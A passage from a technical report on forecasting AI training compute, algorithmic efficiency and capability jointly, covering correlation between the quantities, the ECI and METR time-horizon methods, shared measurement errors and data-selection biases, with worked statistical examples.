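# Quantifying joint uncertainty in forecasts of AI compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability

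## What a joint forecast is and why dependence between the quantities matters

Forecasts of AI progress mostly concern three quantities: how much computation developers use to train a model, how efficiently their methods turn that computation into capability, and how capable the finished models are. Forecasters usually publish a separate range for each. A joint forecast is a single probability distribution over all three, so it also shows how likely a high value of one is to occur with a high value of another. Separate ranges leave this out, which matters because the three quantities are related. Developers with more computation can run more experiments and find better methods, and analysts estimate efficiency partly from the figures for compute and capability.

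### The quantities and their scales

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and results of AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Its growth is the factor by which the compute needed for fixed performance falls each year. If a result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ now, efficiency has tripled. The word "algorithmic" is loose, since much of the gain may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues. The same essay collects published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

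Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. It measures how much compute base-year methods would have needed for the same result. The definition is straightforward only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which is doubtful. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM (an older network design) at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When efficiency gains grow with scale like this, part of the apparent progress in methods comes from growth in compute.

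This report refers repeatedly to two measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview* of the index). The time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, so the time horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model runs. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

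Compute, efficiency and time horizon all grow by multiplication, so forecasters work with their base-10 logarithms. One unit is then an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, and growth of 5× a year is 0.7 OOM a year. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line and effective compute is a sum instead of a product, which makes the uncertainty much easier to handle.

The ECI stays in points because its zero is arbitrary, which makes its logarithm meaningless. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. The scores also already rise roughly in a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, found this linear rise with a method that uses no information about dates or compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has gained 14 points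 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

These choices of scale are conventions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. A correlation calculated on hours will also differ from one calculated on their logarithms, so forecasters have to state the scales they use in a joint forecast.

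### From separate ranges to a joint distribution

The probability distribution of a single quantity is its marginal distribution. A joint distribution covers several quantities together, including the dependence between them. A forecaster can calculate the marginals from the joint distribution but not the reverse, because many joint distributions share the same marginals. Correlation is the usual summary of dependence. It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that above-average values of one quantity tend to occur with above-average values of the other. The marginals and the correlation together fully determine a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They do not do so for other shapes, so two forecasts with the same marginals and correlation can give very different probabilities for extreme outcomes.

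An example with invented numbers shows how much rides on this. Suppose training compute grows 0.7 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, and efficiency grows 0.5 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.20. Both are normal, and whatever rates turn up persist for three years. Effective compute then grows by 3 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 3.6 OOM on average, a factor of about 4,000, whatever the correlation. The spread does depend on it. With correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the three-year total is

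3 × √(0.15² + 0.20² + 2ρ × 0.15 × 0.20),

and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side.

| Correlation (illustrative) | 90% interval for growth, OOM | The same as a multiple | Chance that both rates exceed their medians | Chance of more than 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 ± 0.89 | 510× to 31,000× | 1/6 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 3.6 ± 1.23 | 230× to 68,000× | 1/4 | 3% |
| +0.5 | 3.6 ± 1.50 | 130× to 130,000× | 1/3 | 6% |

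The marginals are identical in all three rows, but the chance of extreme growth differs by a factor of about 13 between the top and bottom rows.

The column on medians follows from a standard result for the normal case, where the probability that both quantities exceed their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). At ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so the probability is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Changes of scale that preserve order don't affect this probability, so it is the same for logarithms as for raw FLOP.

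The example's compute figure matches the historical trend, but its uncertainty about efficiency is probably too small. Epoch AI's essay gives a personal best guess of 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which on a log scale means 1.0 OOM with a standard deviation near 0.55. With a spread that wide, efficiency contributes most of the uncertainty in effective compute, and a correlation of 0.5 widens the interval by about 12%, compared with 22% in the example. The increase is smaller because dependence has its largest effect on the width of a sum when the two uncertainties are of similar size.

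Leaving out the correlation between two quantities amounts to assuming it is zero, as in the middle row of the table. Epoch AI's older interactive model for forecasting transformative AI does this. It draws rates of spending growth and algorithmic progress from separate distributions and multiplies the results to get effective FLOP, and its specification gives no correlation between the draws.

### Calibration and sharpness

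A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, outcomes should fall inside their 90% intervals about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast is. Forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, because very wide intervals, chosen with care, can be calibrated and still be almost useless to a planner.

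Separate ranges can each pass this test while the joint forecast fails it. In the earlier example, the 90% intervals for compute and for efficiency each contain the outcome 90% of the time, whatever the correlation. But if the forecaster assumes zero correlation and the true correlation is +0.5, the 90% interval for effective compute, ±1.23 OOM, contains the outcome only 82% of the time. If the true correlation is −0.5, the same interval contains the outcome 98% of the time and is needlessly wide.

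### Three sources of uncertainty

So far the example has used one correlation for all sources of uncertainty. Real forecasts combine measurement error, parameter uncertainty and future shocks, and the dependence between quantities need not be the same in each.

Measurement error, the gap between a recorded value and the true one, often affects many models at once. When METR moved to a revised and larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On a log scale, the estimated growth rate rose from 0.67 to 0.84 OOM a year, though both estimates used mostly the same AI systems. The same error can also affect more than one measure. Both the ECI and the time horizon show an acceleration in 2024, and *General capability and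 capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a common measurement artefact might explain it. If so, the two series corroborate each other less than they appear to.

Uncertainty about parameters remains even with perfect measurements, because a few years of data cannot determine a growth rate exactly. The range for compute is fairly narrow, with Epoch AI giving a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOM. Efficiency growth is less certain. Analysts often infer it as the part of capability growth that compute does not account for, so overestimating compute growth leads them to underestimate efficiency growth. The dependence between the two estimates is therefore likely to be negative, and their sum may be better known than either one.

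Future shocks are changes that the forecaster's model does not predict even with the right parameters, such as a funding collapse or an unexpectedly good training method. They plausibly push compute and efficiency in the same direction. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as the result of experiments that use compute, so money that buys more compute eventually produces more algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also links the two, attributing 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The link may be loose, though, as Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute.

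Errors from these sources also accumulate at different speeds. An error in the growth rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the horizon. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel, so their contribution grows only in proportion to the horizon. An error in the starting level enters once, and its contribution does not grow. In the effective-compute example, drawing new growth rates each year instead of keeping them fixed would narrow the interval at zero correlation from ±1.23 to ±0.71 OOM.

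The correlation between two quantities can therefore change sign as the forecast horizon lengthens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the estimated growth rates have standard deviations of 0.05 OOM for compute and 0.15 for efficiency, with correlation −0.5, and that the yearly shocks have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10, with correlation +0.5. The overall correlation between growth in compute and growth in efficiency is then +0.13 after one year, zero after two and −0.13 after four. A forecaster who estimates one correlation from yearly changes and applies it to a distant date would get the sign wrong.

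### Decisions that need the joint distribution

Many questions can be answered with a marginal forecast, which covers one quantity alone. Someone planning electricity supply for training runs, for example, can mostly ignore efficiency. But a legislator who sets a compute threshold, imposing duties on models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, has to consider compute and efficiency together. The threshold is a proxy for capability, and it works worst when compute grows slowly and efficiency grows fast, because few models cross it while models below it become powerful. In the illustrative example, the probability that compute growth is below its median and efficiency growth is above its median is 1/6 if their correlation is +0.5 and 1/3 if it is −0.5. Scale-dependent efficiency would reduce the problem somewhat, since smaller models would gain less from better methods.

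Dependence matters even when forecasting how many models will exceed a threshold. Epoch AI projects these counts from investment in the largest training run, the number of models per year, and how many models come near the largest. It builds its conservative and aggressive scenarios from extremes of each input. Suppose each extreme had a 10% chance. All three would occur together in one case in a thousand if the inputs were independent, and in one case in ten if they always reached their extremes together. Judging how seriously to take the aggressive scenario therefore requires an estimate of how dependent the inputs are.

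Planning for a compute slowdown is the clearest example of why dependence matters. There are two reasons to plan for one. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also reports that the leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, which cannot continue indefinitely.

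Suppose compute growth in the example halves, to 0.35 OOM a year. If compute growth and efficiency growth are uncorrelated, expected efficiency growth stays at 0.5 OOM a year, and effective compute still grows by 0.85. If their correlation is +0.5, expected efficiency growth drops to about 0.27 and the total to 0.62, roughly half the original 1.2. Two forecasters who publish identical ranges but assume different correlations would therefore give a government quite different advice.

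Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar result by causal reasoning. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they find that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The evidence for the underlying relation is thin, since they tested it on only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and do not call the result decisive. The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which rules out rapid progress through software alone. Adding researchers as an input changes the fall in the horizon's growth rate only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

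Their causal argument matters because a correlation observed under ordinary conditions does not establish what efficiency would do if a treaty or an export ban forced compute down. Laboratories short of chips might put more effort into efficiency, and the historical correlation would then be the wrong guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, recommends organising forecasts around conditional questions of this sort, such as how a trajectory changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. It also recommends that plans name observable triggers for reassessment. A slowdown in compute is an obvious candidate, but how far it should change expectations of capability depends on the joint distribution and on whether the cause of the slowdown resembles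 anything in the data.

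## Assembling the data and its measurement errors

A joint forecast requires data on AI systems with figures for both compute and capability, on scales that stay comparable over time. The public record contains few such systems. The errors in their figures are also correlated, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will misjudge the uncertainty.

### How few systems have both figures

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data could not support the analysis, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, including 27 closed systems, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, and 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. For each system, Costa checked whether public sources give an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon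 at 50% reliability.

| Systems in Costa's sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight (35) | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All (62) | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Only seven systems in the sample (11%) have both a compute estimate and a horizon, although 69% have a compute estimate and 42% have a horizon. These seven are also old by the standards of the field, because every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate.

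These gaps are not random, because developers choose whether to disclose compute. Costa finds that disclosure depends on whether the system is closed, who made it and when. The usual methods for missing data assume that systems with missing values resemble comparable systems with recorded ones. Here that would mean that compute increases capability at the same rate in the closed models of 2026 as in older or open-weight models. The seven complete cases can't show whether that rate has changed.

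A forecaster can fill in missing compute values from the historical trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, 4× to 6× a year, implies 16× to 36× growth in the two years after a developer's last disclosure, a range 0.35 orders of magnitude wide. The filled-in values provide no evidence on whether the trend continued, so they can't serve as data for estimating compute growth. Inferring compute from capability instead requires an assumption about algorithmic efficiency, which the forecaster usually wants to estimate from the same figures.

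It is safer to treat each missing value as an unknown with a wide distribution and estimate it jointly with the model's other parameters. The forecaster should then repeat the analysis with compute at the closed laboratories set systematically higher and lower. If the forecast changes a lot, it depends more on the assumption about undisclosed compute than on the data.

The ECI partly gets around the gap because Epoch AI also scores open-weight models, whose compute is usually on record. But these models lag behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the score closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. A relation between compute and capability estimated from open-weight models may therefore not hold for the leading closed ones.

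Most of the capability data in the audit also comes from one source, METR's time horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Costa calculates that, by a standard measure of concentration, the record is equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. How much this concentration weakens the evidence depends on how much error the results share. For example, if the errors of any two METR results had a correlation of just 0.1, the 52 results would estimate an average about as precisely as 52/(1 + 51 × 0.1), or 8.5, independent ones.

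The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the systems partly for the compute analysis that failed, so the percentages describe only that sample. Adding the four systems that Costa lists as omitted would raise the number of complete cases to 11 at most, but that list may be incomplete.

### Joining old and new versions of a measure

Even a complete series can become inconsistent when its makers revise the test. METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 of its task suite changed many horizons, as the previous section described. If the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the growth rates used in a forecast stay the same, but otherwise they may change.

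Costa tests this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the new horizon against the logarithm of the old, using seven systems that have horizons under both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision changed every horizon by the same factor. The estimated slope is 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and the same progress looks about 21% faster. METR's estimate of growth since 2023 rose by a similar amount, 26%, with the revision. A forecaster who combined version 1.0 horizons for older models with version 1.1 horizons for newer ones would introduce a false acceleration into the series.

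The slope is estimated from only seven systems. Leaving out one at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 systems. The method also treats the old horizons as exact. Errors in them flatten the fitted line, and errors common to both versions pull the slope towards 1, so the true slope could well be steeper than 1.2. The direction of the distortion is therefore better established than its size.

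A revision can also count as uniform on one scale but not on another. Costa compares six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two scores is 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on logarithms. The tests differ in content as well as difficulty, so none of these figures is a reliable conversion. A forecaster who needs one should estimate it inside the joint model, so that the forecast can include its uncertainty.

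### How the ECI turns benchmark scores into one number

A similar problem arises in the ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because the older ones are too easy for new models and the newer ones are too hard for old models. But many models have scores on several benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses these overlaps to work out which benchmarks are harder. The framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded that paper, and some DeepMind researchers helped design the method, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

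In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian version, which Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, present as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. Each AI model has a capability C, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score μ follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

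A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

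Actual scores scatter around this curve. Epoch AI models the scatter with a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is a noise level that differs between benchmarks. On any one benchmark, the scatter is therefore widest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

Near-perfect scores still measure capability imprecisely because the curve is almost flat near 100%. Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the approximate error in a capability estimate from a single score, in ECI points, as 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ))). With ARC-AGI's slope and an illustrative σ of 0.1, the error is 1.9 points at an expected score of 50%, 3.2 at 90% and 9.6 at 99%. This helps explain why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

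A Bayesian model also needs priors, the distributions of the unknown quantities before it uses the data. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors over a wide range, so the scores determine them almost entirely. Slopes and noise levels have priors whose spread the model learns from all the benchmarks, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores also draw on the other benchmarks' scores. Adding the same constant to every C and D leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does multiplying every C and D by a positive constant and dividing every α by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one.

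A sampling algorithm then produces thousands of posterior draws. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is plausible given the scores. Epoch AI converts every draw to the published scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

A model's published ECI is the average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval. Epoch AI explains that every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

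### Errors that models share

The conversion passes the uncertainty about the anchors to every other model. Suppose the scores put GPT-5 one point too far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conversion then shrinks 21 points to 20, and a model that belongs at 160 gets about 158.6. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), would lose about 2.1 points. Growth of 14 points a year would become 13.3. The error has the same sign for every model above GPT-5 and grows with distance from the anchors, and the frontier is moving further from them each year.

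Benchmarks are another source of shared error. If the statistical model's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty is wrong, so are its capability estimates for every AI system scored on that benchmark. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and offsets it by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. Any remaining bias probably affects several AI systems from the same developer. The intervals don't include that bias, because the statistical model treats the noise in each score as independent.

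Separate intervals for each model omit the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is positive, a forecaster who assumes independence will overestimate the uncertainty in the progress between two models and underestimate the uncertainty in their average level. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the gap between them is 2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 1.3 points, but assuming independence gives 2.8, more than twice the correct value. The standard error of their average is 1.9 points, but assuming independence gives 1.4.

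The remedy is to carry whole posterior draws through the forecast. The forecaster takes one draw, builds the capability series from it, fits the forecasting model and simulates the future, then repeats this for each remaining draw and pools the results. Errors shared by several models therefore remain correlated at every step. Published tables of scores and intervals are not enough for this, but Epoch AI publishes the index's code, so a forecaster should be able to generate the draws.

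Even the full set of draws leaves out some uncertainty, because every draw assumes the logistic curve. The distances between scores depend on that assumption, an objection raised in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A different S-shaped curve could place the same models in nearly the same order with different gaps between them.

Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Forecasters testing their methods on past data therefore need dated copies of the index, since today's scores for 2024 models contain information from later years. They also need to know which method produced each figure. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, before the switch to the Bayesian version, while Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 dates from the week after the switch. Some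 of that eight-point rise may come from the change of method.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method also uses a logistic curve, but it replaces estimated difficulty with something measurable, the task's length in human time. The suite contains about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR models its chance of success on a task of length t as

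p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each AI system and gives less weight to each task in a large family. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates the error with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction.

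METR runs this bootstrap independently for each AI system, which limits its use in a joint forecast. All the systems are tested on the same suite, so if its long tasks are unusually easy, every system able to attempt them looks better. Independent resampling discards this shared error, as separate intervals do for the ECI. A forecaster with the underlying results can keep the shared error by using the same resampled set of tasks for all systems in each bootstrap draw.

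The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much other choices matter. The last column of this table converts those estimates to orders of magnitude.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons of recent models | In OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | ±0.30 |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives | −0.19 |
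| Use of public tasks | 40% lower without them for Claude Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | −0.22 |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | −0.15 (0 to −0.40) |

The shape of the curve matters because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures by a capable system, so a few of them flatten the fit, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

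Task lengths are noisy because few people attempt each task and some lengths are only estimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest lengths in a noisy set are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the systems that reach them. METR estimated this effect by adding more noise to the lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

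When METR applied this correction to Claude Opus 4.6 and left out the public tasks, four versions of the curve gave 50% horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, compared with a headline figure of just under 12 hours. The difference is about 0.35 OOM, or five months of progress at METR's estimated growth rate since 2023. METR warns against relying on the corrected numbers because the extrapolation is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an extreme case, since its horizon was the closest to the edge of the suite.

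Errors shared by two systems partly cancel when a forecaster compares them, but these errors mostly do not, because they inflate the newest horizons and leave the older ones nearly unchanged. They therefore exaggerate the growth rate. For example, if the latest horizon should be 30% lower and one from two years earlier is correct, estimated annual growth is 0.08 OOM too high, so a true rate of 0.76 would look like 0.84.

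In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether an hour means the same along the scale

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model gives each task its own difficulty. Average difficulty rises with human time along a smooth curve whose shape is estimated from the data, but individual tasks and whole task families can lie above or below the curve.

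The model also allows the outcomes of repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. If they were independent, a system should succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of its tasks, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent trials.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

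Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. They used a version of METR's method in which all systems share one slope as the baseline. This is a strong baseline because METR had also found that a common slope predicts best. The new model's average score was better on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the most capable systems, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential trend.

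The new model estimates each AI system's ability as a single number, then converts it into a length of time. Its most useful result for forecasters is that these abilities, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons do. METR's figures therefore seem to work as an ability score expressed in minutes. They can still be good data for a forecast, but forecasters should predict ability first and then convert it to hours, including uncertainty about the conversion.

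That uncertainty becomes large for distant forecasts. No task in the suite is longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one. A forecast of month-long horizons therefore extends the conversion well beyond the data, even if the forecast of ability is good. The flat stretch also affects past growth, because horizons should rise quickly as systems pass through it, even if ability improves steadily. A test for changes in the growth rate could therefore give different answers for horizon and ability.

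### Whether one capability score is enough

The two single-number measures, the ECI and the time horizon, agree fairly well. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The ECI's growth of 14 points a year therefore converts to 2.8 doublings, or 0.84 OOM, a year. This equals METR's revised growth rate since 2023, although the conversion is too rough to expect such a close match.

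However, a single score doesn't show how models' relative performance varies by domain. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering version. The leading model therefore depended on whether a forecast concerned general capability or software automation.

A four-axis extension of the ECI from late summer 2026 tests the point more formally. It gives each model four abilities instead of one and weights them differently for each benchmark. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long multi-step tasks and older question-answering tests. The extended model predicts held-out scores much better than a single-axis model does, so a single number leaves out real differences in what models can do.

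The data can barely support four axes. Only 6% of the possible pairings of a benchmark with a model or human comparison group have scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation produced different axes. The developers had to assume a ranking of the human groups, with experts at least as good as generalists at everything, and to expect each new release in a model family to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

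If scores are estimated on the assumption that models improve over time, a trend fitted to them partly reflects that assumption. The general ECI avoids this problem because it is estimated without release dates. With so few observations, a reasonable compromise is to build the joint forecast on the general ECI and repeat it with the mathematics and software engineering versions. Large differences between the results would mean that the forecast depends on which capability the user has in mind.

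### Record-setting models or all releases

The forecaster must also decide which models to include. One option is to keep only models that scored higher than every earlier one. This suits questions about the best AI available at a given date, and it keeps small, cheap models from pulling the trend down. However, a model can set a record through favorable measurement error as well as ability.

Suppose three models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be 1.7 points too high. With ten such models it will be 3.1 points too high, so going from three models to ten adds 1.4 points of apparent progress. Real records are often this close. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as a record-setter at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, while the previous record-holder, o1, had 142.7 and an interval up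 to 143.7. Choosing the record-holder separately in each posterior draw carries the uncertainty about which model leads into the forecast, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because the flat priors don't pull extreme scores back.

Using only record-setting models also distorts the estimated dependence between compute and efficiency. A model trained with little compute needs unusually efficient methods to set a record, but a model trained with enormous compute does not. Compute and efficiency therefore tend to be negatively correlated among record-setting models, even if they are unrelated among all models. For example, if the logs of compute and efficiency are independent and normal with equal variance, their correlation among the 10% of models with the highest effective compute is −0.71.

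Using all releases avoids selecting only record-setting models, but it mixes models built for different purposes, in proportions that change over time. If the share of small models rose, for example, it would look like a slowdown. A sensible approach is to estimate the relation between compute and capability from all releases with usable data, adjusting for model size and purpose, and to use the record-setting models only to locate the frontier.

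### From irregular releases to quarterly data

Many forecasting methods, including the vector autoregression, need observations at regular intervals, but developers release models irregularly. A common solution is to record the best score at the end of each quarter and repeat it until a better model appears.

In Epoch AI's list of records, the resulting changes are sensitive to exact release dates. The frontier stood at 136.6 after o1-mini in September 2024, 142.7 after o1 in December and 144.6 after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 31 March 2025. This gives a gain of 2.0 points for the first quarter of 2025. If Google had released the model one day later, that quarter would show no gain and the next would show 2.0 points more. Monthly data are worse, since four of the seven monthly changes between September 2024 and April 2025 are exactly zero.

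Repeating values also makes the series look more persistent than the underlying progress. Persistence here means that if the series is above or below its trend in one quarter, it tends to remain so in the next. Imagine that the true frontier rises in a straight line by a points a quarter, and that each quarter has a probability q of bringing a new leading model, whose score has a fresh, independent measurement error. Nothing in this invented world persists. Now let d be the gap between the recorded series and the true line. If a new model appears, the old gap vanishes and d is simply the new measurement error. If none appears, the recorded score stays where it is while the line rises, so d becomes the previous gap minus a. The expected gap is therefore

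(1 − q) × (previous gap − a),

and the correlation between the gaps in neighbouring quarters is 1 − q. If new leaders arrive in half of all quarters, the correlation is 0.5 after one quarter and 0.25 after two. A series with real shocks that halve each quarter would show the same pattern. A forecasting model can't distinguish the two from the recorded series, and will predict that deviations from the trend last longer than they do.

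Joint models face a further problem if all the series come from the same releases, because the shared dates can make the recorded changes correlate. Suppose compute and capability both grow in a straight line, with no shocks. In quarters without a release, both recorded changes are zero, and in quarters with one, both series jump by the growth they missed. The changes then have a correlation of +1. Real shocks and measurement errors would lower the correlation, but timing would still push it up. If the compute figures instead come from different models with other release dates, one series can seem to lead the other only because the dates differ.

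Repeated values are harmless if the question concerns the best public model on a given date, because that quantity stays constant between releases. They mislead when the forecaster wants to learn how the underlying technology develops, and it is then better to leave quarters without a release empty. A state-space model can handle the gaps by treating the frontier as an unobserved quantity that moves every quarter and updating the estimate only when a release provides a measurement. Each measurement enters with its own error, and the forecaster can run the model once for each posterior draw, so that errors shared by several releases remain shared in the quarterly series.

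## Inferring algorithmic efficiency from compute and capability

Analysts infer algorithmic efficiency indirectly, from the part of capability growth that compute growth does not explain. Economists similarly infer productivity from the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain. The estimate therefore includes every other influence on measured capability, such as better data, better architectures and compute missing from the records. Errors in the compute and capability figures also affect the estimate.

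### The accounting equation

Whitfill and colleagues derive the inference for METR's time horizon, assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute. Let g_Y, g_C and g_A be the yearly logarithmic growth rates of the horizon, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute then grows at g_C + g_A.

The equation also needs the elasticity γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. A 1% rise in efficiency has the same effect, because efficiency matters only through effective compute. Therefore

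g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A),

and solving for efficiency growth gives

g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C.

The first term is the growth in effective compute needed to produce the observed growth in capability. Subtracting compute growth leaves efficiency growth.

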